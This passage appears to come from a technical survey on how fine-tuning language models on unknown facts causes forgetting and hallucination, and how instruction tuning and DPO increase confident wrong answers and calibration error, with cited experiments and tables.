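Facts are a cleaner test of what happens when a model fits unlikely responses, because a model usually can't work out a new fact from a general rule. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) asked a model each factual question several times before fine-tuning, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the questions into four groups by how reliably it answered them. A fact was "highly known" if the model always got it right and "unknown" if it never did, with two groups in between. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

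The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it had known before that were not in the training data, and the increase was roughly linear in the number of unknown facts learned. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time worked better than training only on highly known facts, which resembles the results in favour of the middle of a perplexity ranking.

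Later experiments reproduced the main finding. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on known facts outside the training set. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on this test peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A control run with only known facts did not cause the drop:

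| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, taught the model the format and almost none of the new facts. For developers who want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points. On 15,000 Alpaca instructions, where facts appear only incidentally, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation.

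Another experiment in the paper shows that fitting an improbable response isn't harmful in itself. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and about places named with random codes. Learning the facts with realistic names made the model forget real facts, and the damage grew sharply with the number of new facts. Learning the facts with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The researchers conclude that new facts do damage when the model represents them much like facts it already knows.

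A likelihood score would probably not show this difference, because before fine-tuning the model should assign "Greece" a low probability after either kind of name.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts about new individuals learned them slowly, while its knowledge of individuals from pretraining quickly degraded. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly helped. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite evidence that after a model learns new facts, it gives the answers from those facts a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

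### Confident errors after post-training

Fine-tuning can also make a model more certain of its wrong answers. As an earlier section described, the log-probability of a model's own answers tended to rise during fine-tuning, whether or not the answers improved. Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, September 2026) measured the effect on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model that wrote it gave it a likelihood score of at least 0.95. The five base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each. Their instruction-tuned versions, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and usually also preference training or reinforcement learning, made between 560 and 2,061.

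The clearest evidence comes from the Tulu 3 project, which released a copy of Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy | First-token logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
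| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits at the start of the answer, so unlike the margin in earlier sections, it can be large when the model is wrong. Confident correct answers rose from 6% to 25% of all answers, but a score of 0.95 became a weaker sign that an answer was right.

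In a second series, based on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the first-token entropy from 3.15 to 1.98 and narrowed the gap slightly, from 1.59 to 1.47. DPO then widened the gap to 3.85. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. They fell at first because the fine-tuned model gave longer answers in full sentences, whose ordinary function words pulled the geometric mean below 0.95.

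Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the increase in confident errors by giving the instruction-tuned models questions without it. Mistral 7B made 1,630 confident errors with the chat format and 864 without it, compared with 63 for its base model. For Llama 3 8B the numbers were 637, 108 and 18. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the changed weights, but for Llama the format accounts for about 85% of the increase. The paper's accuracy results are also inconsistent. Instruction tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy in one table but raises it on both sets of questions in another. Confident errors consistently increased after instruction tuning, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

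The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the two responses no matter how wide it already is. Huang and colleagues tested a version that stops rewarding a wider gap once the DPO margin reaches a limit, which is lower where the starting model is less certain. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs. With ordinary DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the limit, there were 1,559 confident errors after the eighth epoch, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After one epoch, the two versions differed by only 39 errors.

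Multiple-choice tests show the same loss of calibration. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the entropy over the answer options fell and the calibration error based on those probabilities rose. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 11.8. On MMLU, Mistral 7B's accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.7%, but its calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.3%.

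### What the measurements show about cause

Comparing released models can't show which part of the training made them overconfident. The base and instruction-tuned models that Proskurina and colleagues compared differ in training data, loss function and number of training steps. The Tulu 3 series narrows the cause to a training stage, but each stage also brought new data. Huang and colleagues intervened directly, limiting the margin while keeping the model and preference pairs the same. Their results show that the loss function contributes to confident errors in long DPO training, but not whether some pairs cause more of these errors than others.

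Two experiments in this section changed the data and included a suitable control. Borkar and colleagues compared removing the flagged sequences with removing a random 10%, so the flagged sequences account for the fall in memorization. Kaplan and colleagues used a control without unknown facts to show that learning those facts, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the forgetting. Neither experiment sorted responses by likelihood alone.

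A direct test would be to split one fine-tuning set into likely and unlikely halves with a frozen model, then train one copy of the model on each half and a third copy on a random half, all for the same number of steps. The next step would be to measure held-out loss, exact copying and confident errors for all three copies. The studies above measure these outcomes separately, and none compares training on the three subsets.
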